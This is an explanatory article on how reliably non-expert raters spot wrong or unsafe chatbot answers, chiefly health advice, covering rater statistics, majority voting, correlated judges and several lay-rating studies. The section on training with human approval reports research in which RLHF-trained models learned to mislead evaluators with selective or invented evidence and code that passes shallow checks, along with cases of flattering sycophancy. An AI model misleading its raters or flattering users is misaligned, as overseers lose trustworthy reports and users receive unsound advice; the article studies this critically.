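Suppose that 10% of answers are unsafe, and that two raters each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 85%. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 72% of answers and their kappa is 0.12. Now suppose that both flag any answer that doesn't mention a doctor, and that this rule flags 60% of the unsafe answers and 15% of the safe ones. They now agree on every answer, and their kappa is 1. Each rater's accuracy is 82.5% in both cases. The labels with perfect agreement are less useful, because the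 second rater adds no information.

The rate at which raters agree limits how accurate they can be on average, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. If two raters disagree on 12% of answers, and each answer has one right label, then at least one of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their average accuracy cannot be above 94%.

### Ability and threshold

Raters miss unsafe answers for two reasons. Some cannot tell them from safe ones. Others can, to a degree, but say "unsafe" only when they are very sure. Signal detection theory measures these two problems separately.

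The theory supposes that each answer arouses some level of suspicion in the rater. Suspicion about safe answers follows a bell curve, and suspicion about unsafe answers follows another of the same width, centred higher up. The rater says "unsafe" whenever suspicion passes a threshold. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"), and it measures ability. With H for sensitivity and F for the false alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity:

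d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the rater cannot tell safe advice from unsafe advice at all. The second quantity, c, is the threshold, which is 0 for a rater who leans neither way and positive for one who leans towards answering "safe".

Here is how the rater with 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity would do on 1,000 answers:

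| | Rater says unsafe | Rater says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Safe answers | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

Only 31% of the rater's flags are correct. An answer the rater passes has a 5% chance of being unsafe, half the risk of an answer nobody has checked. The rater's d′ is 0.25 + 1.04 = 1.29 and c is 0.39, a moderate bias towards answering "safe".

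Telling this rater to be stricter moves the threshold but leaves d′ the same. To catch 80 of the unsafe answers, the rater would raise about 294 false alarms, and to catch 90, they would flag half of all the safe answers. A study that reports only a rise in sensitivity therefore hasn't shown that its raters got better at the task.

Experts can also have a high threshold for flagging errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and experts checked the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct assessments, which gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. With the same ability and a neutral threshold, they would have caught about 71% of the errors but wrongly rejected 29% of the correct assessments.

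A single d′ can hide large differences in how well people detect different kinds of error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, gave 800 crowd workers one AI explanation each and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. The explanations justified moral judgements about a picture and a short text. Workers wrongly reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. They caught 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5 for contradictions, 1.4 for invented details and 0.75 for missing steps. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may have found the missing step too obvious to need stating, though this is a weaker excuse for overlooking a missing warning in health advice.

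### Cues that mislead everyone

A surface cue does the most harm when nearly all raters respond to it in the same way, and assertive wording seems to be such a cue. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by chatbots. The workers did well on the usual checks. They rated deliberately mismatched answers lower than genuine ones over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. Their agreement, measured by Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals.

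For a new batch, the researchers told the chatbots to answer in different styles and hid that instruction from the workers. They then marked a sample of about 60 answers per style themselves.

| Style of answer | Factual errors according to the crowd | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, but the crowd reported about a third as many errors in them as in the cautious ones. Even if every flag was correct, the crowd caught at most one in eleven of the errors in the assertive answers. The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

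The samples were small, the researchers acted as their own experts, and the chatbots date from 2023, so the exact rates matter less now than the direction of the results. Hosking and colleagues also found a likely reason for the problem. Workers seem to have formed an overall impression of each answer and let it influence their specific judgements. They marked the mismatched answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can still be true.

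Park and colleagues found a similar effect with newer models. Workers reported errors in 50.4% of explanations with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Their trust in the system hardly changed. These averages are too low to cover only the flawed explanations, so they evidently include sound ones too. It is therefore hard to tell whether confident wording lowered d′ or just made people less willing to flag anything. The effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording caused people to miss some real errors.

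Length and polish can work the same way. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbot answers became more fluent and plausible.

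Researchers can also introduce a shared cue by accident. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts, some of them with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't save time, but people felt more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. If a suggestion is wrong, several people are likely to repeat the mistake, which then looks like agreement. Models also scored much better against these labels than against labels made without help.

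### Training on approval

Raters who miss errors in assertive answers can also affect the chatbots that developers train on their preferences. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the model that predicts raters' choices is called the reward model. Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other chatbots with the same quality ratings. The chatbots differed in other ways too, so this only hints that RLHF increases assertiveness.

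In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Llama 2 to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Thirty-five people hired through a freelancing site had three minutes to judge each answer. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a reward model built from public chatbot ratings, people approved 9.4 percentage points more answers, though the answers were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. With a reward model built for the task, that share rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. In a separate programming test judged by ten students, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned to cite selective or invented evidence and to write code that passed the simple checks people tend to run.

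ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious flaws in the experiment. The training code cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length, which made roughly 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story. The chatbot therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could only learn to sound right. When the reviewers restored the stories, switched to a newer model and made some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

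The reviewers repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the human ratings, so their work weakens the original finding but does not replace it. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check a long source in a few minutes either. That fairly describes a non-expert rating medical advice. The original result may be a reasonable guide to what happens when neither the reward model nor the rater can check the answer, but it is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

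Later work supports the broader worry. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the chatbot became extremely flattering. It told someone who said they felt like a god and a prophet that this was "incredibly powerful". The reviewers at ICLR Blogposts accept that such failures have happened in real products, but attribute them to training on feedback from users rather than from paid raters. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. In a shopping test, it also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains mathematically how a bias in preference data can pass through the reward model into a chatbot's behaviour.

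### What a majority vote does

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to use several and take the majority verdict. If five raters err independently and each flags an answer with probability p, the chance that at least three of them flag it is:

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

For raters with 60% sensitivity and 85% specificity, this gives a majority sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 97%. On the 1,000 answers, the panel correctly flags 68 of the 100 unsafe answers and raises 24 false alarms, while a single rater correctly flagged 60 and raised 135 false alarms. Pooling therefore helps a lot, mostly by removing false alarms.

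That calculation assumes that every unsafe answer is equally hard to spot. Suppose half of them are obvious, so each rater catches 80%, and half are subtle, so each rater catches 40%. Average sensitivity is still 60%, but a majority vote of five raters catches 94% of the obvious answers and only 32% of the subtle ones, less than the 40% a single rater would catch.

This follows from a result the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Adding independent voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less likely if each is more likely to be wrong. With 25 raters, the majority would catch nearly all of the obvious unsafe answers but 15% of the subtle ones.

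Overall accuracy hides this loss, rising from 82.5% for one rater to 94% for the panel of five because safe answers are so common. The research team would see better agreement with the reference labels and might not notice that nearly all the remaining errors were of one kind.

A team can avoid much of the loss by acting on fewer than three flags:

| Rule | Obvious unsafe answers caught (of 50) | Subtle unsafe answers caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 900) |
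|---|---|---|---|
| One rater alone | 40 | 20 | 135 |
| At least three of five | 47 | 16 | 24 |
| At least two of five | 50 | 33 | 148 |
| At least one of five | 50 | 46 | 501 |

For safety work, the two-flag rule looks best here. It catches 83 of the 100 unsafe answers with slightly more false alarms than a single rater, and an expert could review 231 answers instead of 1,000. The three-flag rule makes sense when false alarms do as much harm as misses, which is rarely true of dangerous advice.

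The 40% figure for subtle answers is realistic, since Park and colleagues' workers caught 39.4% of omissions, with a false alarm rate close to the one in this example. If all those omissions were equally hard to catch, a majority vote of five workers would catch about 31%. Hosking and colleagues generally used the most common of several verdicts on each answer, which may partly explain why their crowd figures were so low.

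### When mistakes are correlated

Majority voting also helps less when raters tend to make mistakes on the same answers. A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k raters whose mistakes have an average correlation of φ:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Five raters are worth five votes if the correlation φ is 0, but only 1.9 if it is 0.4. The total can never exceed 1/φ, so with a correlation of 0.4, adding more raters could never raise it above 2.5.

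Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one followed from the other. The reference label for each pair was the majority view of 100 people. The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Using models from different companies barely helped, and each of the three most correlated pairs of models came from two different companies.

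All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Other panels of automated judges are likely to make similar errors even when they are unanimous, though the rate will depend on the task.

Kohli estimates that ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the same kind of task. That is encouraging for human raters, but the estimate uses the human majority as its reference label, so a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer. Measuring shared misconceptions about medicine or money requires reference labels from outside the crowd.

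### The Dawid and Skene model

Majority voting gives a careful rater and a careless one the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, where several observers may record the same fact differently. Researchers now widely use the method on crowd labels.

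With two labels, it works as follows:

1. Give each answer a starting probability of being unsafe, equal to the share of its raters who flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as if they were the truth. Average them to get the base rate. For each rater, add up the probabilities of the answers that the rater flagged, and divide by the total for all the answers that the rater saw. This is the rater's estimated sensitivity, H. The same calculation with "safe" in place of "unsafe" gives specificity, and so the false alarm rate, F.
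3. Recalculate each answer's probability. Start with the odds implied by the base rate. For every rater who flagged the answer, multiply the odds by H/F. For every rater who passed it, multiply by (1 − H)/(1 − F).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

A flag from the rater in the earlier example multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.15, or 4. A flag from someone who marks answers at random multiplies them by 1, leaving them unchanged. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the same steps for any number of labels and recommends the method when raters have different patterns of error.

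The Dawid and Skene method can recover more true labels than majority voting when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators of mixed quality whose error rates differed between two labels. With three votes per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the true labels and the Dawid and Skene method recovered 88.1%. However, the simulation gave each annotator independent errors, which the method requires. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this independence the model's key assumption, meaning that once the true label is fixed, one rater's answer provides no information about another's.

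A shared misconception breaks that assumption. Suppose five people rate 1,000 answers, of which 50 are obviously unsafe and 50 subtly so. All five flag the obvious cases, and nobody flags a safe answer. Four share a misconception and pass every subtle case. The fifth, who has picked up a lot about medicines, flags all the subtle cases too and so rates all 1,000 answers correctly.

Each subtle answer starts with a 20% probability of being unsafe, because one rater in five flagged it. The method therefore treats most of her extra flags as false alarms and lowers her estimated specificity. It also estimates the other four raters' sensitivity at 83%, when they catch only half of the unsafe answers. At the next step, four passes from raters who appear excellent outweigh one flag from a rater who appears prone to false alarms, and the probability drops from 20% to about 0.1%. The estimates soon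 settle at perfect accuracy for the four and a false alarm rate of 5% on safe answers for her, so the method ranks the only perfect rater last.

The votes alone could not have prevented this, because four careful people and one who flags too much would produce exactly the same table of labels. Some later versions of the model also estimate how difficult each item is, but they use only the same votes. Kohli tried the original method on the nine language models, and on the main task it scored 70.7%, slightly below the simple majority. Having an expert label even a sample of the answers that only one person flagged would be a good use of the expert's time, because it would show whether that person was catching unsafe advice or flagging too much.

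### When crowds match experts

Pooled lay judgements have nevertheless done well in some real tests. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known of these and looked at news. Facebook supplied 207 articles that its systems had flagged for fact-checking, many on civic or health topics. Each of 1,128 American crowd workers read the headline and opening lines of 20 articles and rated their accuracy on several scales. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in detail.

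The fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. The average rating from eight workers, balanced between Democrats and Republicans and shown the publisher's name, had a correlation of 0.58 with the three fact-checkers' average rating, which was not statistically significantly different from 0.62. With 22 workers, the correlation was 0.66. MIT News puts the cost at about $0.90 per story.

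This comparison slightly favors the crowd. The 0.62 is the correlation between one fact-checker and another, whereas the crowd was compared with the average of three, which is steadier and so easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker had been as consistent as the other three, their ratings would have correlated with that average at about 0.72. Twenty-two lay readers who spent a few moments on each headline still came close to that.

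Martel, Allen and colleagues review further studies in *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (2023) and reach a similarly favourable conclusion. The strongest reason to believe it is that most individual mistakes are noise. One person misreads a sentence, another is in a hurry, a third is too suspicious, and averaging their ratings removes much of this noise at low cost.

Several features of the news study made averaging work. The researchers chose the workers and assigned the articles at random, so nobody could organise a campaign to flag a particular story. The workers were politically balanced, so partisan mistakes tended to cancel out. They gave graded ratings, which record mild doubts that a yes-or-no vote would miss. The researchers also used the fact-checkers' verdicts to choose the cutoff between "true" and "not true", and the best cutoff was slightly above the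 middle of the scale.

A crowd of 26 workers also classified a larger share of articles correctly when the fact-checkers had been unanimous (82.6%) than when they had not (74.2%). Allen and colleagues reasonably argue that nobody should expect a crowd to settle questions that divide professionals. But experts can be unanimous about an item that lay people find hard. For example, every cardiologist may know that a common painkiller is risky with a particular heart medicine, while hardly anyone else does.

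Health and financial advice meets only some of these conditions. A research team can recruit raters at random, collect graded ratings and use expert labels to set the cutoff. Balancing a crowd against a medical misconception is much harder, because usually no group of similar size makes the opposite mistake. News readers could also consider a publisher's reputation, whereas a chatbot's good and bad answers come under the same name and in much the same style.

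## How well non-experts spot unsafe health advice

In experiments on health advice, non-expert raters have flagged from 13% to 59% of wrong answers. The experiments used different kinds of error and asked different questions, which probably explains much of that range.

Some researchers ask raters whether an answer contains an error, which is close to what a safety evaluation needs. Others ask how far raters trust an answer, or whether they would follow it. These measures can give different results. Someone may doubt advice about a rash but follow it because trying a cream seems harmless, or may trust advice to see a doctor but never book the appointment. None of the experiments below asked non-experts whether the advice could hurt anyone, so they give only indirect evidence of how well people spot unsafe advice.

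Using a chatbot also differs from judging a finished answer, because the user has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to do about the reply. Someone who would have judged a written answer correctly can still make a bad decision because they left out a symptom. Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* covers a randomised trial in which Bean and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots as medical assistants for the public, with 1,298 participants.

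### Finding planted errors

Agarwal, Jin and colleagues ran the most direct test of error detection in *MEDHALU*, a 2026 conference paper. They collected 2,077 health questions with answers from medical sources. For about three-quarters of the questions, they had GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, write a plausible but wrong answer. These answers contradicted medical facts, contradicted themselves, or failed to address the question.

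Thirty non-experts and thirty people with at least a first degree in health or medicine then judged a sample of 500 answers. All were native English speakers in the UK, recruited through the crowd-work site Prolific. Each person had two hours to judge 50 answers, and each answer went to three people from each group. They had to say whether the answer contained a hallucination and, if so, name its type and mark the wrong words.

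Agarwal and colleagues report the results as macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to "contains an error" and "contains no error". For each label, precision is the share of the rater's uses of that label that are correct, and recall is the share of the answers deserving the label that receive it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the two labels' F1 scores. It is useful here because 74% of the answers were wrong. A rater who labeled every answer "contains an error" would be 74% accurate, but would have an F1 of 0.85 for that label and 0 for "contains no error", for a macro-F1 of 0.43. Flipping a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 0.47.

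Non-experts scored 0.57 overall and the medically educated raters 0.70. Both groups did much better on some sets of questions than on others.

| Questions | Raters | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthQA | Non-experts | 67% | 0.65 | 59% | 91% |
| HealthQA | Medically educated | 81% | 0.79 | 78% | 90% |
| MedicationQA | Non-experts | 58% | 0.57 | 55% | 67% |
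| MedicationQA | Medically educated | 73% | 0.71 | 73% | 73% |
| LiveQA | Non-experts | 51% | 0.47 | 47% | 61% |
| LiveQA | Medically educated | 59% | 0.57 | 60% | 56% |

The paper does not give sensitivity and specificity, but its other figures imply them. Macro-recall, which it does give, is the plain average of sensitivity and specificity. Accuracy is their average weighted by how common wrong and sound answers are. For non-experts on HealthQA, macro-recall is 0.75, so sensitivity (H) and specificity add up to 1.50. If 74.8% of the sampled answers were wrong, as in the full set:

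0.748H + 0.252(1.50 − H) = 0.67

This gives a sensitivity of 0.59 and a specificity of 0.91. These calculated rates are approximate, especially for the medically educated raters, whose published precision is somewhat higher than they imply.

Medical education mostly helped people recognise errors. Medically educated raters caught 13 to 19 percentage points more of the wrong answers than non-experts, but the two groups were much closer in specificity, the share of correct answers they accepted as correct. The medically educated raters said they relied on prior knowledge and looked answers up in sources such as UpToDate, BMJ Best Practice and the NHS website, so some of their advantage may come from knowing where to check.

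The type of question made at least as much difference. HealthQA has short questions that medical experts wrote from health articles, such as what the symptoms of tonsillitis are. LiveQA has real enquiries to the US National Library of Medicine, which are about five times as long. In one, an airport worker asks when it is safe to return to work without exposing people to shingles. On the LiveQA questions, non-experts did barely better than chance, and the medically educated raters did not do much better. Probably only about 60 of the 500 answers came from LiveQA, so its figures are the least certain. They are also the most worrying, because people who consult a chatbot about their own health are more likely to ask something like the airport worker's question than a textbook one.

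### The expert agreement figure in MedHalu

Agarwal and colleagues also report that their experts had an average Cohen's kappa of 0.83, which they describe as agreement between the experts and the planted labels. They use this to argue that GPT-3.5 produced the errors it was told to produce.

The kappa of 0.83 cannot describe the same judgements as the accuracy scores. Kappa subtracts chance agreement, so it can never be higher than raw agreement. The experts would have had to match at least 83% of the planted labels to reach a kappa of 0.83 against them, but they matched between 59% and 81%. The rates in the table imply kappas of roughly 0.6 for HealthQA, 0.4 for MedicationQA and 0.1 for LiveQA.

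One possible explanation is that 0.83 measures how well the experts agreed with one another. If so, they agreed closely but were often wrong, which can happen when raters make the same errors. Another is that the figure comes from a different group, since the paper's methods describe 30 medical experts but its ethics statement mentions six. The paper does not confirm either explanation. The detection scores are safer to use because it is clear what they compare.

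The discrepancy also affects the non-experts' results, because if people with medical training often disagreed with the planted labels, some of the labels may be wrong or debatable. One question asks what damage hydrogen peroxide ear drops would do to a broken eardrum. The planted "hallucination" merely tells the person to be careful because hydrogen peroxide can cause damage. That is a poor answer, but it is cautious and contains no false claim, so a rater who accepted it hardly missed a danger. The scores count this kind of miss the same as missing dangerous advice, such as telling parents to wait at least 24 hours after birth before feeding a baby, an example the researchers gave GPT-3.5 to imitate.

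### Chatbot answers that physicians marked down

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, used answers that a chatbot had got wrong without being told to, unlike GPT-3.5, which made its errors on request. They had GPT-3, an even older model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where doctors answer patients. Four physicians marked each AI answer as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate. The researchers then selected 30 AI answers with high marks, 30 with low marks and 30 answers by HealthTap's doctors.

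The study had 300 participants, split equally between three experiments. Each participant read ten questions, with one answer to each. In the second experiment, participants did not know who had written the answers. They said whether each answer was valid, then rated it on several scales from 1 to 5 while imagining that they were the patient.

| | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
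| Called valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

Participants' intentions to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three types of answer. They were about as willing to act on an AI answer that physicians had rated poorly as on a doctor's answer.

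Participants in this study called 13% of the low-accuracy answers and 5% of the high-accuracy ones invalid, which is the closest the study comes to measuring whether they would flag an answer. If we count these as flags, participants were weak at telling the two kinds of answer apart (d′ of about 0.5) and leaned very strongly towards passing answers (c of 1.4). With the same ability and no lean either way, they would have flagged about 60% of the low-accuracy answers, but also about 40% of the high-accuracy ones.

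Weaknesses in the physicians' labels may make these raters look worse than they were. An answer that three physicians called possibly accurate and one called accurate still fell into the low-accuracy group, although none of them had called it wrong. The physicians also seem to have known they were marking AI answers. Shekar and colleagues asked six other physicians to mark AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Three of the original four, who did know the source, rated the AI answers much lower. The two groups were different people, so knowing the source may not fully explain the gap. Still, some of the 87% of "valid" verdicts could well have been right.

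Shekar and colleagues describe the advice that people were willing to follow as potentially harmful, but the physicians in their study judged accuracy and did not separately rate whether an answer could hurt anyone.

The comparison with doctors reflects writing quality more than safety. Many of the doctors' HealthTap answers were hurried and full of typing errors. Participants rated their understanding of these answers at 3.97 out of 5, compared with 4.58 for the accurate AI answers and 4.48 for the inaccurate ones. Readers who struggle to understand a correct answer may well call it invalid.

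In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, and they rated their confidence at just under 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. This shows that they could not recognise AI writing, which is a separate skill from recognising bad advice.

### Current chatbots and lay trust

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 30 questions that people had posted to a medical forum on Reddit. Five physicians and ten non-experts each rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them.

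Physicians scored the advice on accuracy, completeness, urgency, logical consistency and potential harm, while non-experts scored whether it gave clear steps, was easy to understand and was trustworthy.

| Average score from 1 to 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini Pro 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
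| Non-experts: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Non-experts: clear steps | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Non-experts: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that physicians told the models apart while non-experts rated them all about equally well. Non-experts did so on only one of their three scales, trust, where the models are 0.15 points apart. They ranked the models in the same order as the physicians for clear steps, and in the opposite order for ease of understanding.

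The clear-steps result is weak evidence that non-experts give more useful ratings when asked a concrete question than when asked a general one about trust. With only three models to rank, non-experts and physicians could easily have put them in the same order by chance. Within each model's answers, non-experts' scores for clear steps had no significant correlation with physicians' scores for accuracy, completeness or harm.

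The study's trust question was also a weak test of judgement. Non-experts rated whether the advice sounded reliable and believable, and the example of low trustworthiness was a claim that herbal tea cures heart attacks. None of the answers contained anything that absurd. For every model, physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings. The models differed mostly in completeness, which is hard for non-experts to judge. The non-experts never rated safety, so the study cannot show how many harmful answers they would have caught.

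Ratings were inconsistent within both groups. The paper's appendix gives an intraclass correlation, ICC(2,k), of 0.49 for the average of the five physicians and 0.50 for the average of the ten non-experts. Individual non-experts were less reliable than individual physicians, because it took twice as many of them to reach a similar score. By the standard formula for panels of different sizes, one physician's rating has a reliability of about 0.16 and one non-expert's about 0.09. To reach 0.8, a panel would need about 21 physicians or 40 non-experts like these.

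This is partly because the answers were all fairly good, so there was little difference to detect. The physicians' low figure also fits wider evidence that doctors often disagree about AI answers. The ten non-experts are too few to represent the public, and they were mostly students or graduates in Europe, with an average age of about 25.

Noise in the scores also limits how closely the two groups' ratings can match. Their average scores had reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.50, so they could not be expected to correlate much above 0.5, even if both groups were judging the same quality. Non-experts' trust correlated with physicians' accuracy scores at 0.47 for Gemini's answers, close to that limit, but at only 0.12 for Claude's and 0.03 for ChatGPT's. The correlation between trust and potential harm was between −0.34 and −0.01 and was not statistically significant for any model.

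### When people rejected wrong advice

Non-experts did much better in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), a survey of 115 people, mostly from Germany, the UK and Switzerland. Participants saw 15 short chatbot conversations, three about each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's high fever. The advice was accurate in ten conversations and inaccurate in five. Participants rated how much they agreed that the advice was accurate, that the chatbot sounded confident, that they would follow the advice and that they would seek a second opinion.

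Participants trusted the advice about two points less on a seven-point scale when it was wrong. They also said they were less willing to follow it, averaging 3.1 for wrong advice and 5.1 for accurate advice. Age, gender, earlier use of chatbots for medical advice and self-rated health literacy had no significant association with trust.

In the published counts, people disagreed that wrong advice was accurate in 333 of 575 judgements, or 58%. They wrongly rejected accurate advice in 156 of 1,150, or 14%. These counts give a d′ of 1.3. Both rates are close to those of the imaginary rater in the earlier worked example.

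Many people chose the neutral option for wrong advice. A safety team could treat "neutral" as a flag, which would raise sensitivity to 77% and the false alarm rate to 25%. The d′, a measure of how well people tell wrong advice from right advice, would be 1.4, so the change would almost entirely be a lower threshold for flagging advice. It may still be worthwhile, because a person's uncertainty about advice on chest pain is a useful warning.

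People found some of the wrong advice much easier to reject than the rest:

| Wrong advice about | Wording | Rejected | Neutral | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 77% | 12% | 11% |
| A child's high fever | Confident | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| A rash | Confident | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| Headache with visual disturbance | Tentative | 42% | 23% | 36% |

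Denecke and Gabarron found that participants rejected the wrong advice on heartburn most often, and that the wrong advice on chest pain was among the least often rejected. These results do not support their suggestion that false reassurance is easier to detect for problems that people know to be serious, such as chest pain or a feverish child, than for a rash or heartburn.

The content of the advice seems a better explanation. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the problem because heartburn is "never dangerous". Few people need medical training to distrust that claim. The headache answer said it was "probably just eye strain or dehydration" and recommended rest and water, which is what a sensible friend might say. The headache answer's error is also more dangerous, because sudden vision trouble can be a sign of something that needs urgent care.

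The design may have made the task easier than ordinary rating. Participants saw three conversations about the same problem in a fixed order. For chest pain, the wrong advice came between two accurate answers, and the contrast may have exposed the error. The researchers also decided which advice was accurate without asking a clinician, but this probably matters less than the order because they chose clear-cut cases.

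### Tone, disclaimers and source labels

Earlier experiments on other kinds of text, by Hosking and colleagues and by Park and colleagues, found that confident wording led people to report fewer errors. Denecke and Gabarron conclude that tone made little difference to how people saw the chatbot, but this does not necessarily contradict the earlier findings, because their participants barely noticed the difference in tone. Accurate answers written to sound confident scored an average of 5.4 out of 7 for confidence, and those written to sound tentative scored 5.3.

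Accuracy did affect how confident the advice sounded to people. Accurate advice averaged 5.4 and inaccurate advice 4.0, even though three of the five inaccurate answers were worded confidently. Advice apparently sounded more confident to people when they believed it. The survey therefore cannot show what happens when readers do notice a confident tone, but it does show that they may not take "probably" or "maybe" in AI-written advice as a sign of doubt.

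In the *Chat but Verify* experiment mentioned earlier, a health chatbot gave everyone false information. Liao and Sundar assigned some people a highly conversational version and others a less conversational one, and the first group found the information more credible. The researchers attribute this to a weakening of what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement.

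The false claims included some that Liao called "ridiculous", so a conversational style can evidently increase trust in even blatant errors. But the finding is only a comparison between two styles, and people may have doubted the claim about ginger and chemotherapy in both versions, just less in the conversational one. Because nobody received accurate information, the experiment can't show whether the conversational style made people worse at telling good advice from bad or just more trusting of everything.

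Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more careful. Each participant got either no means of verification, a small warning icon, a button they had to click to check the information, or an optional version of that button. According to McVerry, the icon alone did not help. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. People who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, so the compulsory button is a fairer test of whether the tool itself lowers trust.

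Generic disclaimers seem to have about as little effect as the warning icon. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, the share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% across the seven answers with a disclaimer, and it was often just as high for answers without one. The disclaimers varied in wording and appeared on different advice, so their effect can't be cleanly estimated from the survey, but people seemed to respond mainly to the symptom and the advice. Raters may still count "consult a healthcare provider" at the end of a dangerous answer in its favour, though neither study tested this.

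People find health advice modestly less credible when they are told it came from AI. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, randomly told 1,502 American adults that the advice came from a human nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point credibility scale, advice attributed to the nurse scored 3.53, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The researchers removed anyone who couldn't correctly name the source, so the effect would probably be smaller among people who pay less attention to labels.

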